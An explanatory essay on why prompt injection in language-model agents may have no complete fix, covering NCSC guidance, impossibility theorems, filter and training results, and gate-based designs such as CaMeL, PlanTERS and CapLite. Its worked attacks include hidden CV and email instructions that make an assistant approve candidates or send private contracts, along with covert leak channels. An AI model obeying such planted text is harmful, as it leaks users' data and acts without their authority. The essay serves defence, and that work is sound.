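Alice's mail agent depends on a language model, and nobody has proved that such a model will ignore every malicious instruction in the text it reads. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases with a fix that works whatever an attacker types. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection may have no such fix, and researchers have since published several theorems that seem to support this.

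### Instructions and data

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. To look up a customer's balance, a careless program might build a command by inserting whatever the customer typed as their name between quotation marks in some fixed text. A customer called O'Brien breaks this command by accident, because the apostrophe is also SQL's closing quotation mark, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. In an SQL injection attack, someone does this deliberately to add commands of their own.

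Parameterised queries prevent this. In an example from GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022), the program sends the command with a question mark in place of the name:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program then supplies the name separately. The database already has the structure of the command, so it can only compare the name with those in its table. Some parts of a query can't be parameters, and programmers have to protect those in other ways. But where a parameter is possible, it stops every attack through that input, including attacks nobody has thought of.

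In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a language model has nothing like the question mark that marks the place for data in a parameterised SQL query. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that instructs a model to score a CV and then gives it the CV. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. If the CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the candidate, the model has no built-in rule for assessing that sentence rather than obeying it. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

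Developers can put markers around the CV to label it as data, and train the model to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not as a hard security boundary. Well-written software can make the labels themselves trustworthy by preventing a stranger's text from being labeled as a trusted message, but the model may still respond to them incorrectly. A database follows fixed rules about what counts as a command, while a model has only learned from examples to behave differently after a certain marker, so nobody can show that it always will, even if it does almost every time.

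Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn this weakness into a theorem. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same list whether the token came from the developer or from a stranger. Suppose someone had to guess where a piece of text came from by looking only at the numbers inside the model. If both sources are equally common, the lowest error rate anyone could achieve is

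½ × (1 − *TV*).

Here *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of text. It is 0 if the representations are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. With a *TV* of 0.98, even the best guesser would be wrong 1% of the time.

At the first stage of processing, *TV* must be below 1, because words such as "help" appear in both trusted and untrusted text. Later stages combine each token with its surroundings, including any markers, and could in principle separate the two kinds of text completely. Pant and colleagues assume, without proof, that this doesn't happen. They also exempt models that process the two kinds of text separately, and systems in which something other than the model authorises actions. Their argument therefore supports David C's diagnosis of today's standard designs, but it doesn't show that every possible language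 model has the same weakness.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program that acts for someone using powers that the person doesn't have. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a mostly true story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could use a compiler and name a file where it should save debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in one of the company's own directories, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer once named the billing file as the place for the debugging information, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

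The customer had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler did what its programmers had intended. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, since the directory held other sensitive files and Tymshare might add more.

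Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for their own debugging file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler, so the compiler could not overwrite that file for them.

Alice's agent is also a deputy, because it uses Alice's access while reading messages from strangers. Capabilities solved the compiler's problem because the compiler did its two jobs in separate parts of its code, so a programmer could give each part the right authority. A language model produces every request from all the text it has received, so no part of its code deals only with what the stranger wants. This is why David C calls the model inherently confusable and advises designers to make attacks less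 likely and less damaging instead of waiting for a fix.

### The Defense Trilemma

One way to make attacks less likely is to put a filter in front of the model that rewrites dangerous prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved in April that, under certain conditions, such a filter cannot have all three of these properties:

- Continuity: similar prompts have similar filtered versions, with no sudden jumps.
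- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt is safe after filtering.

Let *f(x)* be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt *x* would be, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold *τ*. Let *D(x)* be the filtered version of *x*. The proof has four steps:

1. The filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, so *D(x)* = *x* whenever *f(x)* < *τ*.
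2. If prompts shade gradually from safe to unsafe, the safe set has an edge. Some prompt *z* on this edge is not safe, but there are safe prompts as close to it as anyone likes. Since the score has no sudden jumps either, *f(z)* must be exactly *τ*.
3. Take a series of safe prompts that get closer and closer to *z*. The filter leaves all of them unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must leave *z* unchanged too, so *D(z)* = *z*.
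4. The filtered version of *z* therefore still has a score of *τ*. This is not below *τ*, so the filter is not complete.

Suppose, for example, that every prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its score is that number, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The filter leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so it can turn 0.5 into a safe prompt, such as 0.1, only by making a sudden jump.

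Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof by computer, so the remaining question is how well its assumptions fit real prompts.

| Assumption | Meaning | Fit to text |
|---|---|---|
| Connected prompts | The set of all prompts is in one piece, with no gap between the safe ones and the rest | Poor: text changes by whole characters, and nothing lies between "cat" and "car" |
| Continuous score | A tiny change to a prompt makes only a tiny difference to the harm | Doubtful: adding "not" can reverse an instruction |
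| Safe and unsafe prompts both exist | Some prompts score below the threshold and some above it | Good for many models, though one that the researchers tested never went above the threshold |
| Continuous filter | A tiny change to a prompt makes only a tiny difference to its filtered version | Poor for filters that either block a prompt or let it through, better for those that gently rephrase |
| Safe prompts unchanged | The filter never alters a harmless prompt | Fair: developers aim for this, but real filters raise false alarms |

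The theorem also requires that distinct prompts can be separated from each other, which is true of text. The last assumption in the table can be relaxed, because a similar result holds for filters that rewrite safe prompts but barely change their scores.

The researchers answer the objection about gaps by noting that a smooth surface can pass through any finite set of measured scores, and they apply the theorem to that surface. But *z* may be a point on the surface between real prompts, and an attacker can't type a prompt that lies between "cat" and "car".

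They also proved a version for finite sets, which doesn't need continuity. It shows that a complete filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn some different prompts into the same one. For example, if the filter turns a malicious prompt into "Summarise this invoice", the model can't distinguish the result from a genuine "Summarise this invoice", which the filter leaves unchanged. The filter can still be secure, since its job is to remove the attack, but anyone who wants to detect or investigate attacks has to examine the text before the filter changes it.

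The main theorem's conclusion is also limited, because it proves only that there is a prompt exactly at the threshold. If the threshold is strict enough, the model's response to that prompt might be a polite refusal. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the harm score rises steeply near the threshold while the filter can lower it only gradually.

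One of their experiments shows how much depends on continuity. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to prompts arranged on a grid by how indirectly they asked for something harmful and how strongly they appealed to authority. Of the 82 squares with data, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated filters that could move a prompt a limited number of squares. With a limit of one square, 55 squares remained unsafe. With a limit of five, three did, and with a limit of eight, none did. These filters make sudden jumps, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A real filter would probably do worse, because it would have to estimate scores that the simulation already had.

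Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not rule out training a model to resist attacks, changing its architecture, blocking prompts outright, checking its output, combining several defences or having a person review its actions. In their introduction, they give classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as examples of what the theorem covers, but they later list classifiers that simply accept or reject prompts as exceptions. Given these exceptions, the theorem limits only one kind of filter and gives little reason to think that prompt injection is unavoidable.

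### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter normally uses less computing power than the model it protects. Developers could use an equally capable filter in place of the model, but that filter would then need protection itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can be enough to defeat a filter.

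Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the classic version, opening the puzzle takes a long series of multiplications, and cryptographers believe that adding more computers doesn't make it faster. The puzzle's creator knows a shortcut, so creating it is quick. If a model has time to finish the computation and a filter doesn't, the model can read a message that looks like random noise to the filter.

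Ball and colleagues showed that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The model, which they designed for the proof and admit is contrived, looks for puzzles in its prompts, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. The theorem therefore shows that no such fast filter can protect every possible model, much as undecidability shows that no procedure can check every program. A fast filter might still protect a particular model that doesn't behave this way.

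The researchers reply that attackers sometimes exploit weaknesses that seemed contrived. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that people had considered mainly theoretical.

Another of their theorems concerns filters that check a model's answers, and it holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. Here they also construct the standard of harm, so that no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The theorem matters most where the consequences of an answer are hard to judge, as in their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. It matters less when a filter only has to stop payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list.

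Experiments with real filters also suggest that a weak model makes a poor filter, although they don't test the theorem. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used one language model to remove malicious instructions from text before an agent running on GPT-4.1 read it. They tried four well-known attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Without the filter, at least one of the four succeeded in 54.5% of cases. With the older GPT-3.5 as the filter, this fell to 6.8%, but the filter missed 16% of the contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. When GPT-4.1 filtered its own input, no attack succeeded and both error rates were below 1%.

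The best result therefore came from a filter as capable as the model it protected, and every text needed an extra pass through a language model. Shi and colleagues report that their filter also withstood attacks designed to get around it, but the figures above come from fixed attacks, which can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

Even a model that never confused instructions with data would have to decide which data to believe. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives an email requesting a travel refund and mentioning that the department head has approved it. The mention of approval is a claim, not an instruction, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignored all such claims would also ignore genuine approvals.

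In an argument published in May, they compare a refund that the department head has approved with one for which an attacker has made up the approval. Suppose that everything the agent can see is the same in both cases, even after it has made every check available to it. It must then pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore pays the false request with probability *p* and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

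Suppose the agent receives 1,000 of these emails, of which 990 are genuine and 10 are false. If it always pays, it pays all 10 false requests. If it never pays, it refuses all 990 genuine ones. If it pays 90% of the time, it pays about nine false requests and refuses about 99 genuine ones. The theorem doesn't show which policy is best, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

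This proof is not specific to language models. A human clerk who had only the email would face the same choice. The clerk would probably phone the department head, and the agent could similarly look for the approval in the finance system or check a digital signature. If the check is reliable, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem no longer applies.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge they haven't proved that such indistinguishable situations exist in every deployment. They expect them to become more common as agents act more independently, because each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make. How serious this is depends on the job. An office can require a matching record for every refund, but it would struggle to keep records to confirm every claim in ordinary business email, such as a warning that an important client is losing patience.

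To test how existing defences handle unverified claims, the two researchers created 4,200 pairs of realistic work emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to act. In the other, it made a neutral remark, for instance that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained the stock phrases of prompt injection attacks.

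The researchers gave all 8,400 emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector made by Meta. They measured how often each version would rate a randomly chosen email with a claim of permission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, called AUROC. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. A developer could train a detector to recognise such claims, but it would also flag the true ones, because it has access only to the email and not to what the user has authorised.

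The researchers also had two models act as email assistants. When the user had asked only for a summary, the models should have sent nothing, but Meta's Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The claim made little difference, so most of these mistakes came from misjudging what the user had authorised. Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%.

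Neither model sent anything in 4,300 conventional attacks, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original model. Training a model to ignore malicious text may also make it less likely to report that text.

Clearer instructions helped more. In another 100 scenarios, without an attacker, an email thread contained a task the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

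### What training can achieve

Training can make models much more resistant to conventional prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) identified two weaknesses in SecAlign's training. It used simple, fixed attacks. To keep the model useful, it also encouraged the model to stay close to the original model's behaviour, even on text containing attacks, where the original behaves badly.

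When a training example contains an attack, SecPO trains the model to stay close to what the original model would have done without the attack. The researchers can work this out because they add the attacks themselves and still have the clean text. They also train on stronger attacks, which they get by having another language model make 240 attempts for each example and keeping the best one.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, after each kind of training. The adaptive attacks on AgentDojo made 800 attempts at each task, and the researchers counted a task as broken if any attempt succeeded.

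| Test | No defence | SecAlign training | SecPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attacks | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Following simple instructions, most successful of three adaptive attacks | 100% | 94.0% | 13.3% |
| Difficult agent tasks, strong fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

SecAlign did almost as well as SecPO against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but gave hardly any protection once attackers could adapt. SecPO cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to about a ninth of the rate without any defence, without making the model noticeably less useful. The model's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions was 88.9% before training and 89.1% afterwards. This is strong evidence that training can help and that a more secure model need not be less capable.

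These results don't show whether training works better than filtering. PromptArmor recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but that result comes from four fixed attacks on a different model. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warn against directly comparing defences that act on different parts of a system.

SecPO also addresses a narrower problem than the one Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent has been told which text to trust, and they exclude cases in which it has to work this out. Even when an agent has been told that the text of the refund email is untrusted, it still has to decide whether the approval is real.

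### A falling rate and a guarantee

An attack success rate measures only the attacks researchers tried, so it can't guarantee that a model will resist everything an attacker could send. SecPO's 8.8% comes from attacks that broke seven of 80 tasks. Every task may be equally vulnerable, with each attempt having about a 1 in 8,700 chance of success. In that case, 8,000 attempts per task would break about 60% of the tasks, and 80,000 would break almost all of them. Or seven tasks may have a weakness while the other 73 are immune, in which case further attempts would make no difference. The test stopped at 800 attempts per task and can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

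A model that makes no mistakes in a test can still make them later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in 100 scenarios once the user had given clear instructions, but a model that makes mistakes 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result.

*TRAP* (2026) goes further and proves that neither training nor prompting can reduce the chance of a model leaking private information to zero. The theorem applies to models that choose each token from their whole vocabulary using a standard formula called softmax. If the model gives token *i* a score of *s*<sub>i</sub>, the probability of choosing it is

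e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>, with the sum taken over the whole vocabulary.

The chance of a leak is always greater than zero, however low the score. *TRAP* adds that this chance approaches certainty as the attack gets longer, though the length needed might be impractical.

An attack's chance of success may be above zero but still small enough to ignore, like the chance of guessing a 128-bit key. Cryptographers can calculate that chance for a randomly chosen key, but nobody can do the same for the best possible attack on a language model, so its owners have only the success rates that testers have measured so far.

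*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that developers can only measure and reduce the risk inside a model, but can prove limits they impose on its authority from outside. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to write, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Alice might accept an agent that a persistent attacker could trick in seven tasks out of 80 if the worst it could do is misfile her mail, but she would be unwise to let it pay invoices on its own.

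## Boundaries that hold when a component is compromised

Nobody can guarantee that a language model will resist every malicious email, so any firm limit on what Alice's assistant can do must be enforced outside the model. A security boundary is a line in a system that data or commands can cross only after passing an enforced check. The check works the same way whether the component behind it is working correctly, making a mistake or under an attacker's control.

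Suppose a stranger emails Alice to ask when she is free to meet next week, and hides an instruction in the message for AI assistants to include her contracts in the reply. Alice doesn't notice it and asks her assistant to answer the email. The assistant can read her mail, open her calendar and private files, and send messages. With no boundary, a single model reads the hidden instruction, opens the contracts and sends them to the stranger, with valid permission for every step.

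### What makes a check a boundary

In 1972, the Air Force panel behind James Anderson's report described an ideal check, which it called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user's programs may do. The panel made three demands of any real version:

- It must always run. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same demands.
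- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

The panel showed how the Honeywell HIS 635 computer failed these demands. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have met the demands either, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to check, and testers had broken into it several times.

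In Alice's assistant, the natural place for a monitor is between the model and its tools. The model can only produce text that requests an action, and a short conventional program, which I will call the gate, decides whether to carry it out. The gate might refuse to open the contracts folder while the assistant is answering mail. It has to cover every route, since an assistant with an unrestricted browser could send data out by loading a web address that contains it. A gate that asks another language model for a verdict fails the demand for complete analysis. (What a gate should do when it breaks down is a separate design question.)

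An instruction in the prompt, such as "Never send contracts to strangers", is only a request, because the model may follow the stranger's text instead. A designer can tell a boundary from a request by assuming that the attacker writes the model's output directly. The instruction then has no effect, but the gate still blocks access to the folder.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Even a perfect gate can't enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) proved that monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. These are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A program that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and nothing it does later can repair the breach.

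One of Schneider's examples is the rule "never send a message after reading a file". The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state that blocks all sending. This would keep Alice's contracts from the stranger, but if her calendar counts as a file, it would also stop the assistant from telling the stranger when she is free.

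A rule that the assistant must eventually answer every customer is not a safety property, because an answer could still come no matter how long a customer has waited. A monitor that can only stop a program can prevent wrong actions but can't make the program perform the right one. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some additional rules.

Rules about the flow of information are fundamentally harder to enforce. Suppose the assistant replies "Yes, Tuesday". Whether this reveals anything about the contracts depends on what the assistant would have written if the contracts had been different, and a monitor can observe only what it did write. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which can also forbid harmless behaviour. Any gate that protects secrets in this way can therefore be expected to block some legitimate work.

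The gate's designer must also find every way that information can get out. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program without the program passing the customer's data to its owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could encode data in the bill its owner receives. It could open and close a file that its owner is also trying to open, so that each success or failure conveys one bit. It could also vary its load on the machine while another program measures the changes in speed.

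Lampson called paths such as the last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. Total isolation would close them all, but the program could then not call any other program, including the operating system. An easier option is to limit how much information each channel can carry.

For example, Alice's gate might let the assistant send strangers only the words "yes" and "no". A hijacked assistant could still use each answer to leak one bit of a secret. A random ten-character password drawn from 64 characters contains 60 bits, so 60 answers would reveal it. If the gate allows three answers in total, their wording can reveal at most three bits, although their timing might reveal more.

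### Dropping the model's privileges

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't open Alice's files or send mail in her name, so her assistant shouldn't be able to do either once it has opened a stranger's message.

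This applies least privilege to an agent whose needs change during a job. When the assistant opens the email, the gate withdraws its access to files and outgoing mail, and the assistant shows Alice a summary. The hidden instruction then can't make the assistant open files, and it can't send data out either, provided that Alice's screen doesn't load images or links from the summary. But the assistant can't send the reply, so Alice has to do it herself.

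Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, offers a related test, which is whether a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable way to prevent attackers from using this combination to steal data, and that the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

The test covers only theft. An assistant with no private data could still send Alice's colleague a message in her name, asking the colleague to approve a payment.

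Designers can also reduce an assistant's powers before it starts. To arrange meetings, it needs to know when Alice is free, but not whom she is meeting. An ordinary file permission can only grant or refuse access to the whole calendar, whereas a rule written for this application can release only her free times. One reason Schneider gives for writing security rules for particular applications is that they can come closer to the minimum access a task needs.

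### Designs that keep the assistant useful

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that aim to preserve more of an agent's usefulness. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. As a result, the agent can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks.

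In the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant decides what to do before it reads anything from outside:

1. The model sees only Alice's request and writes a plan: read this email, look up her free times, reply to the sender.
2. Conventional software carries out the plan and refuses any other action.
3. The model fills in the details, such as the wording of the reply.

The stranger can no longer add "open the contracts" to the plan. But the model that writes the reply has read the hidden text, so the stranger can still influence the wording. If that model has also seen the full calendar, the reply could include the names of Alice's other clients. The risk is greater if the plan contains an open-ended step such as "find whatever the sender wants", because the hidden text can then steer the search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the model could hide what it finds in invisible characters,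 so even someone checking the reply carefully might miss it.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. (LLM stands for large language model.)

1. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, but never sees the stranger's text.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and has no tools. The privileged model asks it which week the stranger means.
3. Conventional software stores the answer under a label, such as WEEK, and shows the privileged model only the label.
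4. When the privileged model uses the label in a tool call, the software substitutes the stored answer.

The hidden text never reaches the model that controls the tools. If the software also accepts only a date as the quarantined model's answer, the stranger can at most make the assistant look up the wrong week. The protection is weaker if the quarantined model drafts the whole reply from the email and the calendar, because that model can put anything it has read into the draft.

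A false answer can also change which branch of a fixed plan runs. If the plan is to accept urgent meetings and decline the rest, the stranger can get the meeting accepted just by making the quarantined model report that it is urgent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and shows that it can work even against a design with additional defences.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it one step at a time. As *SPA* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels each value with its origin and a list of who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy for that tool.

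For Alice's email, the records might look like this:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | The stranger's email | Alice and the stranger |
| Requested week | The stranger's email | Alice and the stranger |
| Free times that week | Alice's calendar and the requested week | Alice |
| Contracts | Alice's files, which the program never opens | Alice |

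The free times depend on the calendar, so they inherit its restriction, and the interpreter stops the program from sending them to the stranger. A strict policy thus blocks the legitimate reply as well as the theft. To let the reply through, Alice must approve it or someone must write a rule allowing the assistant to release free times. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls such a release declassification. The opposite exception, endorsement, lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, such as when the assistant takes the recipient's address from the email.

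*SPA* points out that CaMeL's protection depends on people writing a correct and complete policy for every tool. If someone marks the whole calendar as suitable for release, the interpreter will let the names of Alice's clients out.

The tags can also miss information revealed by the program's choices. Suppose the program sends "yes" if Alice's notes mention a merger and "no" if they don't. Neither word came from the notes, but the choice between them reveals whether the notes mention a merger. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should prevent this leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that a policy can reveal a secret by blocking an action, much as Lampson's file locks could.

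The catalogue treats CaMeL as an example of its code-then-execute pattern. Three others suit narrower jobs:

- Action selector: the model translates Alice's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. The stranger's text can't reach the model, but a developer has to think of every useful action in advance.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each message and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it contains an invoice. Other software acts on the collected answers. A malicious message can misrepresent itself but can't affect how the system treats the others.
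- Context minimisation: the system deletes text once it has served its purpose. A shop's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database query and then delete the question, so that a trick in it can't shape the final answer.

### What PlanTERS proves

These designs block some attacks by construction, but their exact guarantees are hard to state. A traditional standard, noninterference, requires that nothing the stranger receives depends on Alice's private data. An assistant that tells people when she is free violates this standard because its answers depend on that data.

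*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a different standard in a framework called PlanTERS. The framework compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same gate, but whose model never obeys instructions in outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if anything an attacker can learn from it, they could also learn from the reference agent.

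More precisely, let *Sec(r)* be the secrets in a run *r* of the agent, *Act(r)* the text that the attacker supplies, and *Obs(r)* what the attacker sees. Two runs, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, leak the difference between secrets *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> if

*Sec*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = *s*<sub>1</sub>, *Sec*(*r*<sub>2</sub>) = *s*<sub>2</sub>, *Act*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = *Act*(*r*<sub>2</sub>) and *Obs*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *Obs*(*r*<sub>2</sub>).

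The agent leaks information if the same email produces visibly different results when the secrets differ. It is secure relative to the reference agent if the reference agent can also leak every such difference, perhaps in response to another email.

Suppose Alice has authorised her assistant to send her free times to anyone who requests a meeting. If an instruction hidden in a stranger's email makes the assistant send them, that doesn't count as a leak, because the stranger could have learned them by requesting a meeting. Sending the contracts would count as a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send those.

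Dongol's main result, the fence theorem, supports the rule about dropping privileges. Suppose that as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the gate permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Every plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes only one tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, not one that depends on a secret. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines including the case studies.

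The gate should withdraw the tools before the assistant reads the email. Otherwise the model could follow the hidden text while it still has access to them. This is dangerous even if the assistant hasn't yet opened the contracts, because its memory may contain private data from an earlier session. If the gate later restores the tools, it should also start a new session that contains nothing from the stranger. Otherwise the old instruction may still be there when Alice makes her next request.

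PlanTERS also evaluates other defences. Marking outside text as data doesn't prevent leaks if the model ignores the marks. Allowing the assistant to send one message is unsafe, because a hijacked model can use that permission to send the contracts, and the gate then blocks the legitimate reply. Approving the exact recipient and text is much safer, though an attacker who measures response times might still learn whether a secret matches the approved reply. CaMeL-style tags passed Dongol's test, but only because the gate blocked every reply containing private data, including the one Alice wanted.

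A gate that refuses everything also passes, so designers have to test usefulness separately. The standard can also be too lenient. Suppose the assistant tells anyone whether their guess at a four-digit code is right. A wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 codes. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant reveal the code outright, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

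PlanTERS covers only leaks, so it doesn't address the case where the stranger makes the assistant delete Alice's mail. Its theorems hold only if outsiders can't write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't qualify as one. They also exclude tools whose answers depend on the question, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

### Who writes the rules, and what they cost

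A gate needs rules for each task, and writing them by hand takes time, so several defences have the agent's own model write them. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Thirteen were small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

In each defence the researchers tested, the model writes something that conventional code then enforces. The model writes a list of permitted actions in Progent, a graph of planned tool calls in IPIGuard, and a planned sequence and a checklist in DRIFT. In CaMeL it writes the program, but people write the policies. CapLite, the researchers' own design, doesn't let the model write any rules.

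| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent relied on the model to decide what to permit, and the model's mistakes let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Its rules also blocked legitimate work. Larger models didn't reliably write better rules. Among the Qwen3 models, the success rate of attacks against Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, because larger models followed hidden instructions more often and their rules didn't block enough additional attacks to offset this.

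CaMeL's mistakes mostly stop it from completing the task. If the model writes a faulty program, the interpreter can't run it, and one model produced no working program in 68% of cases. CaMeL's low completion rate is therefore partly due to small models writing poor code. Gemma-4-12B, which failed to write a working program only 3.3% of the time, completed 55.5% of attacked tasks with CaMeL and 63.4% with no defence. CaMeL stopped all the attacks on it, whereas 357 of 929 succeeded without a defence. But the completion rate of the biggest model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, still fell sharply with CaMeL, from 77.9% to 47.5%.

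CapLite uses fixed code to sort tools by name and description into those that only read and those that change something. The model commits to a list of changes after reading only the user's request. It may then look up information, but it can't add to the list. The code carries out a change only if every recipient, amount, object and destination appears in the user's request or the user confirms it.

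Xu and colleagues tested how much these restrictions matter by removing them from eight of the models. When they let the model add changes after reading outside text, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they removed the final check on recipients and other details, 106 did.

Alice's request to "answer this email" doesn't include the stranger's address, so CapLite would stop and ask her to confirm it. After that, the hidden text couldn't add a recipient or a second message. But the guarantee doesn't cover the wording of a message, and outside text can influence which files the model looks up. Here the recipient she confirms is the attacker, so CapLite would still allow a reply that quotes the contracts. To prevent that, Alice would need a separate rule denying the assistant access to the contracts. The zero in the table shows how well CapLite prevents unauthorised actions, but it is much weaker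 evidence about leaks like this one.

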